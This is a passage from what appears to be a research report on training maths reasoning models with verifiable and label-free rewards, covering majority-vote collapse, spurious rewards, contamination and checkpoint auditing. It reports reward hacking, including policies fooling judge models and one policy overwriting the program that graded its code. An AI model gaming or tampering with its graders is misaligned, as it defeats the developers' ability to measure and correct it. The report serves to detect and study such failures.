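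Some of the gains may reflect better presentation rather than better mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2% and shortened its average solution to those problems from 2,339 tokens to 624. Solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may have mainly learned to finish and state an answer.

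### Wrong labels, right rewards

At the start of the AIME run, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose six of 64 solutions to a problem give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer, and the other 56 give various other wrong answers. The label is wrong, so the six wrongly get a reward of 1 and the two wrongly get 0. But the other 56 correctly get 0, so 87.5% of the rewards are right.

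If the majority answer is correct, every reward is correct. If 37% of problems have a correct label and the rest resemble this example, 92% of rewards are correct (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.875), as in the AIME run. Zuo and colleagues call correct rewards from a wrong label "lucky hits".

The 92% figure makes the labels look safer than they are. On a problem with a wrong majority, every solution that earns a reward is wrong. If GRPO used all 64 solutions in the example, each of the six rewarded solutions would have an advantage of +3.11, and each of the others, including the two right ones, would have −0.32. Youden's J for this problem is about −0.10, so training on it alone would make the policy worse. The run probably succeeded because the policy applied what it learned from the correctly labelled problems to the mislabelled ones.

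Lucky hits also become rarer as the policy's answers converge. The table continues the example, assuming that the label stays wrong on this problem and that 37% of all labels stay right.

| Solutions with the wrong majority answer | Right solutions | Average reward on this problem | Right rewards on this problem | Right rewards on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.09 | 87.5% | 92% |
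| 32 | 1 | 0.50 | 48% | 68% |
| 60 | 0 | 0.94 | 6% | 41% |
| 64 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 37% |

Once all solutions to each problem give the same answer, the observed reward is at its maximum, and the share of correct rewards equals the share of correct labels.

### Why voting sharpens the policy

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that repeated voting pushes a policy towards this kind of agreement. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. If β is the strength of a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, the best policy for the next step gives that answer with probability

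$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, three full updates would raise its share from 20% to 40%, then 65%, then 83%. A real gradient step achieves only part of that increase, but if the majority answer stays the same and every step makes some progress, its share approaches 100%. He and colleagues trained a policy on each of four problems separately, and the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to over 98% within 50 steps.

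Sharpening raises accuracy on problems where the majority answer is correct, but it eliminates correct answers that are in the minority. Average accuracy can hide this loss. Gupta and Joshi cite results from three models that lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems after majority-vote training and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer to a problem never changes. In practice, training on one problem also affects the answers to others. This can correct a wrong majority, as it seems to have done in TTRL, but it can make a right majority wrong.

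### The rise and fall of label-free training

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 problems, using majority votes as labels. On three benchmarks, the policy at first matched or beat one trained with correct answers. Benchmark accuracy then fell while the observed reward kept rising. The share of rewards that were correct dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. The result meets this report's definition of reward hacking, although the policy could raise its reward just by making its own answers agree more often, without exploiting a flaw in an external verifier.

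Four rewards based on the policy's confidence also produced early gains and later decline. Rewarding a solution's total probability led to very short solutions, because each additional token lowers the probability. Two rewards for low entropy, meaning predictable tokens, led to repetitive text. The fourth, self-certainty, rewards token predictions that are far from uniform. Its decline was gradual, like that of majority voting.

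The training settings mostly affected when the collapse happened. With majority voting, runs with 32 solutions per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass through the data. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even runs with the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong label: either the policy's most probable answer is wrong, or that answer is right but happens to lose the vote. Counting more solutions in each vote helps only with the second cause. In the first case, it hastens the collapse by rewarding the wrong answer more consistently. For example, if the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and the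 same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins 27% of votes among nine solutions but only about 5% of votes among 65.

### Using the collapse to compare models

He et al. propose using the timing of the collapse to judge how well a model suits reinforcement learning. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are right. For the figure to fall that low, the majority answer must become wrong even on problems where it was initially right, which sharpening the initial votes could not cause alone.

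The step at which a model collapses predicts how much it would gain from ordinary training with correct answers. Developers can't use it to anticipate a collapse, because they have to train the model until it collapses to measure it. OLMo-2-7B collapsed at step 34, and ordinary training raised its AIME 2024 accuracy by only 0.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 245 and gained 6.7 points, and Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed at step 383 and gained 17.1. Among the seven models tested, no model gained less than one that collapsed earlier. But the five that collapsed last were all Qwen models, so the measure may partly reflect differences between model families.

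Measuring the collapse for all seven models, with settings chosen to speed it up, took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them with correct answers. He and colleagues say that the measure needs no correct answers, but their definition of a right reward requires them. Without an answer key, a developer could see that the policy's answers were converging, but not whether they were converging on the right ones.

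### Why small test sets fare better

The size of the training set matters more than most of the settings. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds.

A policy can apparently memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 when training on 32 problems and about twice that with 512. GRPO probably contributes to this difference, because a problem produces no more updates once all its solutions agree. A small set reaches that point quickly, while a large one keeps supplying problems on which the policy's solutions still differ.

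Test sets are often small enough that training on their majority-vote labels improves accuracy. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024, without a collapse. In another run, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen because the initial majority answer was wrong. Almost all the labels stayed wrong, yet accuracy on both competitions rose slightly. Improvement on problems outside the training set is therefore poor evidence that the majority labels were right.

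Training on a small set of problems does not prevent collapse if the model knows too little. In tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, TTRL collapsed on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 with both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had solved less than 1% of them before training. Preparing the model first can help. Rahman and colleagues found that training Llama-3.2-3B on mathematical texts and worked solutions made it more tolerant of wrong references and also let it learn from rewards it generated itself.

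### Checking the majority answer with a proof

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the majority vote only to propose an answer. Their system translates the problem and that answer into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1. The system needs only one check per problem, however many solutions the policy writes.

If the system finds no proof, it penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. With α as the majority's share of the solutions and c as the strength of the penalty, the rewards are

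- **Majority answer:** −cα + cα²
- **Any other answer:** α(z − z̄) + cα²

Here z is the share of the other non-majority solutions that give the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z over all non-majority solutions. Suppose four of eight solutions to Natalia's problem give 24, three give 72 and one gives 144. If the system finds no proof for 24 and c = 1, the rewards are −0.25 for 24, +0.33 for 72 and 0 for 144. They sum to zero over the group, and the differences between them provide a training signal for GRPO.

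This fallback can do harm when the majority is right. If six solutions gave the right answer, 72, and two gave 24, a failed proof search would make 72 less probable and 24 more probable. The search can fail because the proof is hard or the translation is poor. A mistranslation can also cause a false positive, as in the Lean benchmarks described earlier. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers the system accepted were wrong.

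The proof check recovered nearly all the benefit of an answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that one model averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks when trained with the proof check, compared with 35.56% when trained with correct answers. The results for the other two models were similarly close.

### Buying labels and weighting votes

Another option is to obtain correct answers for some of the problems and use majority votes for the rest. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for selecting the problems for which correct answers would be most valuable. Gupta and Joshi report that correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when this method selected the problems, but not when they were selected at random.

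A rough calculation shows why it matters which problems are selected for labeling. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the majority was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 problems. Obtaining correct labels for a random 20% of problems would fix a fifth of these errors and leave 20.7% of the labels wrong. If all of that 20% were problems the majority got wrong, only 5.85% of the labels would stay wrong. On AIME 2024, where the majority was wrong on 73.33% of problems, even this perfect selection would leave more than half the labels wrong. Selection is imperfect in practice because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong until someone checks the answer.

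A third option is to give more weight to votes from solutions that pass a check with an external tool. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round and how such a check can overturn it. Training on the weighted votes beat training on a plain majority vote on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed the check were right.

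Such a weak check can help because it only needs to pass right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a wrong answer has eight votes and the right answer has six, and the check passes one of the eight solutions and three of the six. If a passed solution counts as five votes, the right answer wins 18 to 12. Discarding every solution that failed the check made results worse. A strict filter can remove all the right solutions to a problem, while weighting still counts them.

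These results don't show which remedy is best, because the tests used different models, benchmarks and measures of success. The proof check has the strongest result when measured against an answer key, but it works only on problems that a system can translate and prove. Buying labels suits developers who can pay experts, and weighting votes requires only a modestly informative tool.

### Why internal remedies only delay the failure

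Many other methods try to stabilise training without outside evidence. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) lists several, including RESTRAIN, which penalises low-confidence solutions, and SPINE, which updates only the tokens where the policy is most uncertain. Co-Reward uses the majority answer to a rephrased problem as the label for the original. Chen and colleagues observe that this usually only delays reward hacking, because a shortcut can eventually spread to both versions.

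Wang, Wang and colleagues developed a DPO method that makes smaller updates when the vote is close. When all the sampled solutions to a problem agree, the method also stores them, and it returns to them if a later vote gives a different answer. It matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 comparisons. But it was designed for votes that might change with a new sample, and it also collapsed on AIME 2025 with the two weakest models.

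None of these methods can tell from the votes alone whether the majority answer is right. Suppose that 50 of 64 solutions agree on each of two problems, but the majority is right on only one. A rule that uses only the votes cannot reward one majority and reject the other. Smaller updates, stored solutions and softer labels can slow the reinforcement of the wrong answer, but they cannot reveal that it is wrong. Online Label Refinement has the same weakness when it replaces a reference, though the original references give it some outside evidence.

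A policy can sometimes provide useful evidence by checking an answer instead of voting on it. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a suitable expression is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base judged its own solutions, the share of correct rewards fell at around step 200, then recovered and stayed above one half while true accuracy kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. The approach should suit mathematics problems whose answers are easy to test, such as equations in which the policy can substitute its solution.

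## Monitoring a training run and judging its result

A training log records only the observed reward, so a developer needs evidence from outside the training loop to detect reward hacking. The developer needs to be just as careful with the final evaluation, because even training with random rewards has raised some benchmark scores.

### Auditing checkpoints

At fixed intervals, the developer randomly samples recent solutions that earned a reward, one per problem, and checks them with a verifier that is not used in training. Adding a smaller sample of rejected solutions lets the developer estimate the true reward and plot it beside the observed reward, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

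The auditing verifier should have different weaknesses from the training verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine leading judge models made such similar mistakes that together they gave about as much information as two independent votes. They also describe policies trained against reasoning judges that learned to write answers that fooled the separate evaluation judge too. Someone should solve part of the sample from scratch, as in an audit before training.

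Audits need to be frequent because exploitation can start early. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases planted in a judge after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Auditing every 50 steps would usually leave a usable checkpoint from before exploitation began.

### A worked example

Suppose a 600-step run uses a rule-based checker with a language model as a second check. An audit before training found that about 2% of accepted solutions were wrong. Every 50 steps, the developer re-checks 300 accepted and 100 rejected solutions.

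| Step | Observed reward | Wrong among 300 accepted | Right among 100 rejected | Estimated true reward | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 6 | 10 | 54% | 2% |
| 100 | 58% | 7 | 9 | 60% | 3% |
| 150 | 66% | 21 | 8 | 64% | 13% |
| 200 | 79% | 66 | 8 | 63% | 47% |

At step 150, the verifier accepts 66% of solutions. Of the accepted solutions, 93% are correct, as are 8% of the rejected ones, so the estimated true reward is 0.66 × 0.93 + 0.34 × 0.08, or 64%. The observed reward starts below the true reward because the verifier makes more false rejections than false acceptances, but by step 200 it is 16 points above. The change in the gap is therefore more informative than its size at any one step.

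A simple stopping rule is to pause the run when an audit finds that at least 14 of the 300 accepted solutions are wrong. If the share of wrong solutions stays at 2%, the rule pauses the run by chance in about 0.3% of audits, or in about 4% of runs with twelve audits. If the share rises to 7%, a single audit triggers a pause about 96% of the time. In the example, the rule pauses the run at step 150, while both rewards are still rising.

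The developer then draws a second sample to confirm the result and reads the wrong solutions to find what they have in common. After repairing the verifier, the developer should resume training from step 100, the last checkpoint that passed. By step 150 the policy already produces the trigger more often and may keep doing so after the repair.

The estimated true reward is less useful as an alarm. At step 200 its margin of error is about four points, too large to tell whether the true reward has fallen or stalled. It is more useful for deciding when a healthy run has stopped improving. For example, the developer could end the run after three audits without a gain larger than the margin of error, and keep the checkpoint that does best on a set of clean problems. The final score must come from other problems, because choosing the best of several checkpoints favours those that scored well by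 chance.

### What other warning signs can show

A widening gap between the two rewards is the most direct sign of reward hacking, but a steady gap can be harmless, as it was with the incomplete programming tests described earlier. Gupta and Joshi report that the gap kept growing in the logic task where the policy learned to list labels, and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500.

The false-positive rate can also rise without any exploit, because a better policy may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Reading the accepted mistakes side by side helps to distinguish the two causes, since an exploit tends to leave the same phrase or format in many of them. In a test with artificial exploits by coding agents, a language model that compared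 ten records at a time detected exploits with an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.45 for one that did not. The model that compared records still missed most exploits that left no obvious trace in the text.

Shrinking or repeated outputs are easy to track. The developer can log the average length of answers, the share that are empty and the share that begin with the same few words. These measures would have revealed the policy that gave 94% of its answers the same generic opening. However, in the majority-vote training by Zuo and colleagues, solutions to the easiest problems became 73% shorter while accuracy rose, so a change in length is a reason to read some solutions before deciding whether to stop the run.

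A falling pass@k reveals losses that can be missed when average accuracy is rising. Even training with correct labels can concentrate the policy on fewer lines of reasoning, so the drop does not show what caused the losses. A high pass@k can come from lucky guesses.

Some developers also watch the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's outputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, and that in a run on hard problems accuracy and entropy fell together. Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy as a sign of a healthy run.

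A warning sign can disappear and then return. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which a policy could overwrite the program that graded its code. The policy stopped trying after its first attempts failed, but it later tried again and succeeded. One policy, trained from Phi-4-mini, eventually used the exploit in 99.9% of its solutions, and only 1.2% of its programs worked. The audits should therefore continue at the same rate after a suspicious pattern fades.

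### Random rewards that raised accuracy

A run can pass every audit and still give a misleading final score. In *Spurious Rewards*, for example, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems and replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
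| Majority vote of the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Only wrong answers that match an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| 1 or 0 at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

J is zero when rewards are random, so the model of Rad and colleagues predicts only drift. Many of the rewarded solutions were right, but this does not help because GRPO subtracts the group average and penalises right solutions as often as it rewards them.

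The gains depended strongly on the model and the benchmark. Llama and OLMo models improved little or became worse with spurious rewards. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

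### Does clipping amplify existing habits?

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability would otherwise cancel out on average. But clipping usually blocks further changes in the same direction once the probability has changed by more than 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.5, clipping's effects in the two directions roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, so clipping blocks only decreases, and training makes likely tokens even more likely.

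Reinforcing a model's existing habits helps if those habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Forcing the model, before training, to begin its answers by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, but doing the same to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points.

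Code use cannot fully explain the gain from random rewards. If every answer had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain that random rewards produced. Shao and colleagues present code as one example of a useful habit and mention less repetition as another.

Shao and colleagues also trained the model without clipping, in three ways, and saw no reliable improvement, though some runs did improve, depending on the random seed. The first version of their paper leaves the exact mechanism open, while the abstract of the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

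Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their runs with the same model and training problems, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs. The unclipped part points in a random direction and tends to average out, while a small bias can add up over hundreds of steps.

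### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the gains came from *contamination*, meaning that the model's pre-training text included the benchmark's problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

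Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, each with 5 or 10 operations, and trained on 700 of each kind. Correct rewards produced steady progress. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-operation problems that mostly vanished on the 10-operation ones, and rewarding the worse answers made performance collapse. They conclude that mathematical strength cannot explain the MATH-500 result, since a strong model should also have gained on the new problems.

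The test doesn't fully support that conclusion because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. They are long calculations with decimal answers, the reward was a number between 0 and 1 instead of a right-or-wrong label, and the model may have had no useful behaviour on these problems for training with random rewards to amplify. Contamination and clipping are also compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability.

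They also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B started out much better on MATH-500 without the chat template, the fixed wrapper that marks the user's and the model's turns, and that training mostly closed this gap. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have been available without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by Shao and colleagues' team, reports a 19.4% improvement over the default prompt from a prompt unrelated to mathematics.

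### Do strong models gain more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already solve most of their training problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping, although the run broke down around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B improved on a training set of old AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no consistent progress on the same set. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little on MATH-500, though Shao and colleagues had seen it improve after about 100 steps.

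These results show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen2.5-Math, but they don't rule out contamination. QwQ comes from the developers of Qwen. In one place Chen and colleagues call the Llama family uncontaminated, but elsewhere they say that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

Their theory also explains less than they claim. It measures how much random labels reduce the push towards right solutions that correct labels would give. With 16 solutions per problem, the average loss is 4 units if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are. In both cases this is the entire push, so the average push that remains is zero. The theory can therefore explain why accuracy fluctuates less in a strong model, but not why it rises.

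### The latest evidence

Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) tested all three explanations on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used newly generated word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. At the end of general pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training that checkpoint with correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average, while training it with random rewards added 4.3. After a further 5 billion tokens of training on more carefully selected text, the model solved 13.5%, and training with random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from four of the eight random-reward runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

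In another experiment, both checkpoints trained on the same sets of solutions with the same random labels. After training on solutions written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. The accuracy of the solutions cannot explain this difference, because they were the same for both.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 random-reward runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A policy can't learn mathematics from nonsense questions and random labels, so training probably made it more reliable at applying mathematics it had already learned. They acknowledge that it may only have learned a better way to write out its answers.

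However, the effect is erratic. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The selected text also included material focused on particular tasks, so the new problems may have been in a familiar style.

Researchers still disagree about why training on random labels can raise a model's score. Clipping, memorised problems and unused skills may each contribute, and the studies differ in prompts, models and settings. But random labels contain no information about which solutions are right, so any gain from them must come from something the model already had. A rise in Qwen2.5-Math's MATH-500 score is therefore poor evidence that a reward was accurate.

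### Baselines that isolate the value of the labels

The most useful control is a second run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with correct labels raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than training with random rewards. Random-reward runs vary so much that a single one is not a reliable baseline. A run that rewards any boxed answer shows how much of the gain comes from learning the format.

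Evaluations should also compare the trained model with the original model given its best prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model prompted with worked examples, which is easy to test. By that standard, some published gains reflect little more than poor prompting of the original model.

A method should also work on more than one family of models. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues tried TTRL, the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, on ten models. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but often gave no gain on the others.

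Contamination affects much of the evidence on label noise, since many of the experiments use Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500. Comparing two rewards on the same model is safer than relying on total gains, because contamination raises both scores. But contamination can also hide the harm from wrong labels. If any reward is enough to bring out memorised answers, a policy trained on wrong labels may score nearly as well as one trained on right labels.

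### New problems, equal budgets and several runs

Problems published after the model's training data was collected are the best protection against contamination, and the partial-prompt test is a useful check on older ones. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 80% of each problem and answered 58.0% of MATH-500 correctly but none of AIME 2025. The test should use several cut-off points, because a model can guess a short ending. Wu and colleagues found that the same model completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 problems word for word from the first 80%, but none from the first 60%. A low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, since the model may have seen a problem in different words.

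The trained and original models must also have the same number of attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, it has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Giving the trained model eight attempts and the original one would therefore show a large gain even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for both models.

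When published models were re-tested with the same grader and their scores averaged over 32 answers per problem, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, compared with a reported 46.7%. Some other models scored lower in the original reports than in the re-test, so the differences reflect inconsistent measurement as well as choices that raised the reported scores. The random seed and sampling settings alone moved AIME scores by three to five points, the equivalent of one or two problems.

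Averaging many answers measures one trained model more precisely, but it does not show what another training run would produce. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds. That may be too few when runs differ as sharply as they did in Mao and colleagues' experiment. Even if only half of all runs improve, all three will improve one time in eight.

Training can also make a model answer questions it would previously have left unanswered. Tu and colleagues found that, on a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Models trained to imitate reasoning showed a similar change, so it is not specific to reinforcement learning. The change can still make overall accuracy misleading.

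### What a training study should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol, with each item based on a problem in the studies they reviewed.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version, extraction settings and the kinds of answer it covers, and separately the grader for the final evaluation |
| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own solutions at the start and end of training, any pattern in the errors, and the results of deliberate attacks on judging models |
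| Training | A trusted reward beside the observed one, the final and best checkpoints, pass@1 and pass@k, and the variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | Several model families, random-reward and format-reward baselines, new benchmarks, a contamination test, and results by problem and category |
| Training without an answer key | The share of rewards that are right, not only the share of majority answers |
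| Data | Checked reference answers, imitation data selected by true reward, and published verdicts and code |

The protocol would make studies much easier to compare. Its measurements at the start and end of training would not be enough to manage a run, since the false-positive rate in the worked example rose from 3% to 47% in 100 steps. The protocol also leaves out matched sampling budgets and any check of the reasoning behind correct answers.

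Checking the reasoning in a small sample of answers can change the verdict on a training run. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, and people read 200 correct answers from the original model and 200 from the trained one. If the reasoning is valid in 90% of the original model's correct answers but only 75% of the trained model's, the estimated share of problems solved with valid reasoning has gone from 54% to 52.5%. That difference is too small to show a decline with samples of this size, but there is no sign of the ten-point improvement seen in accuracy.
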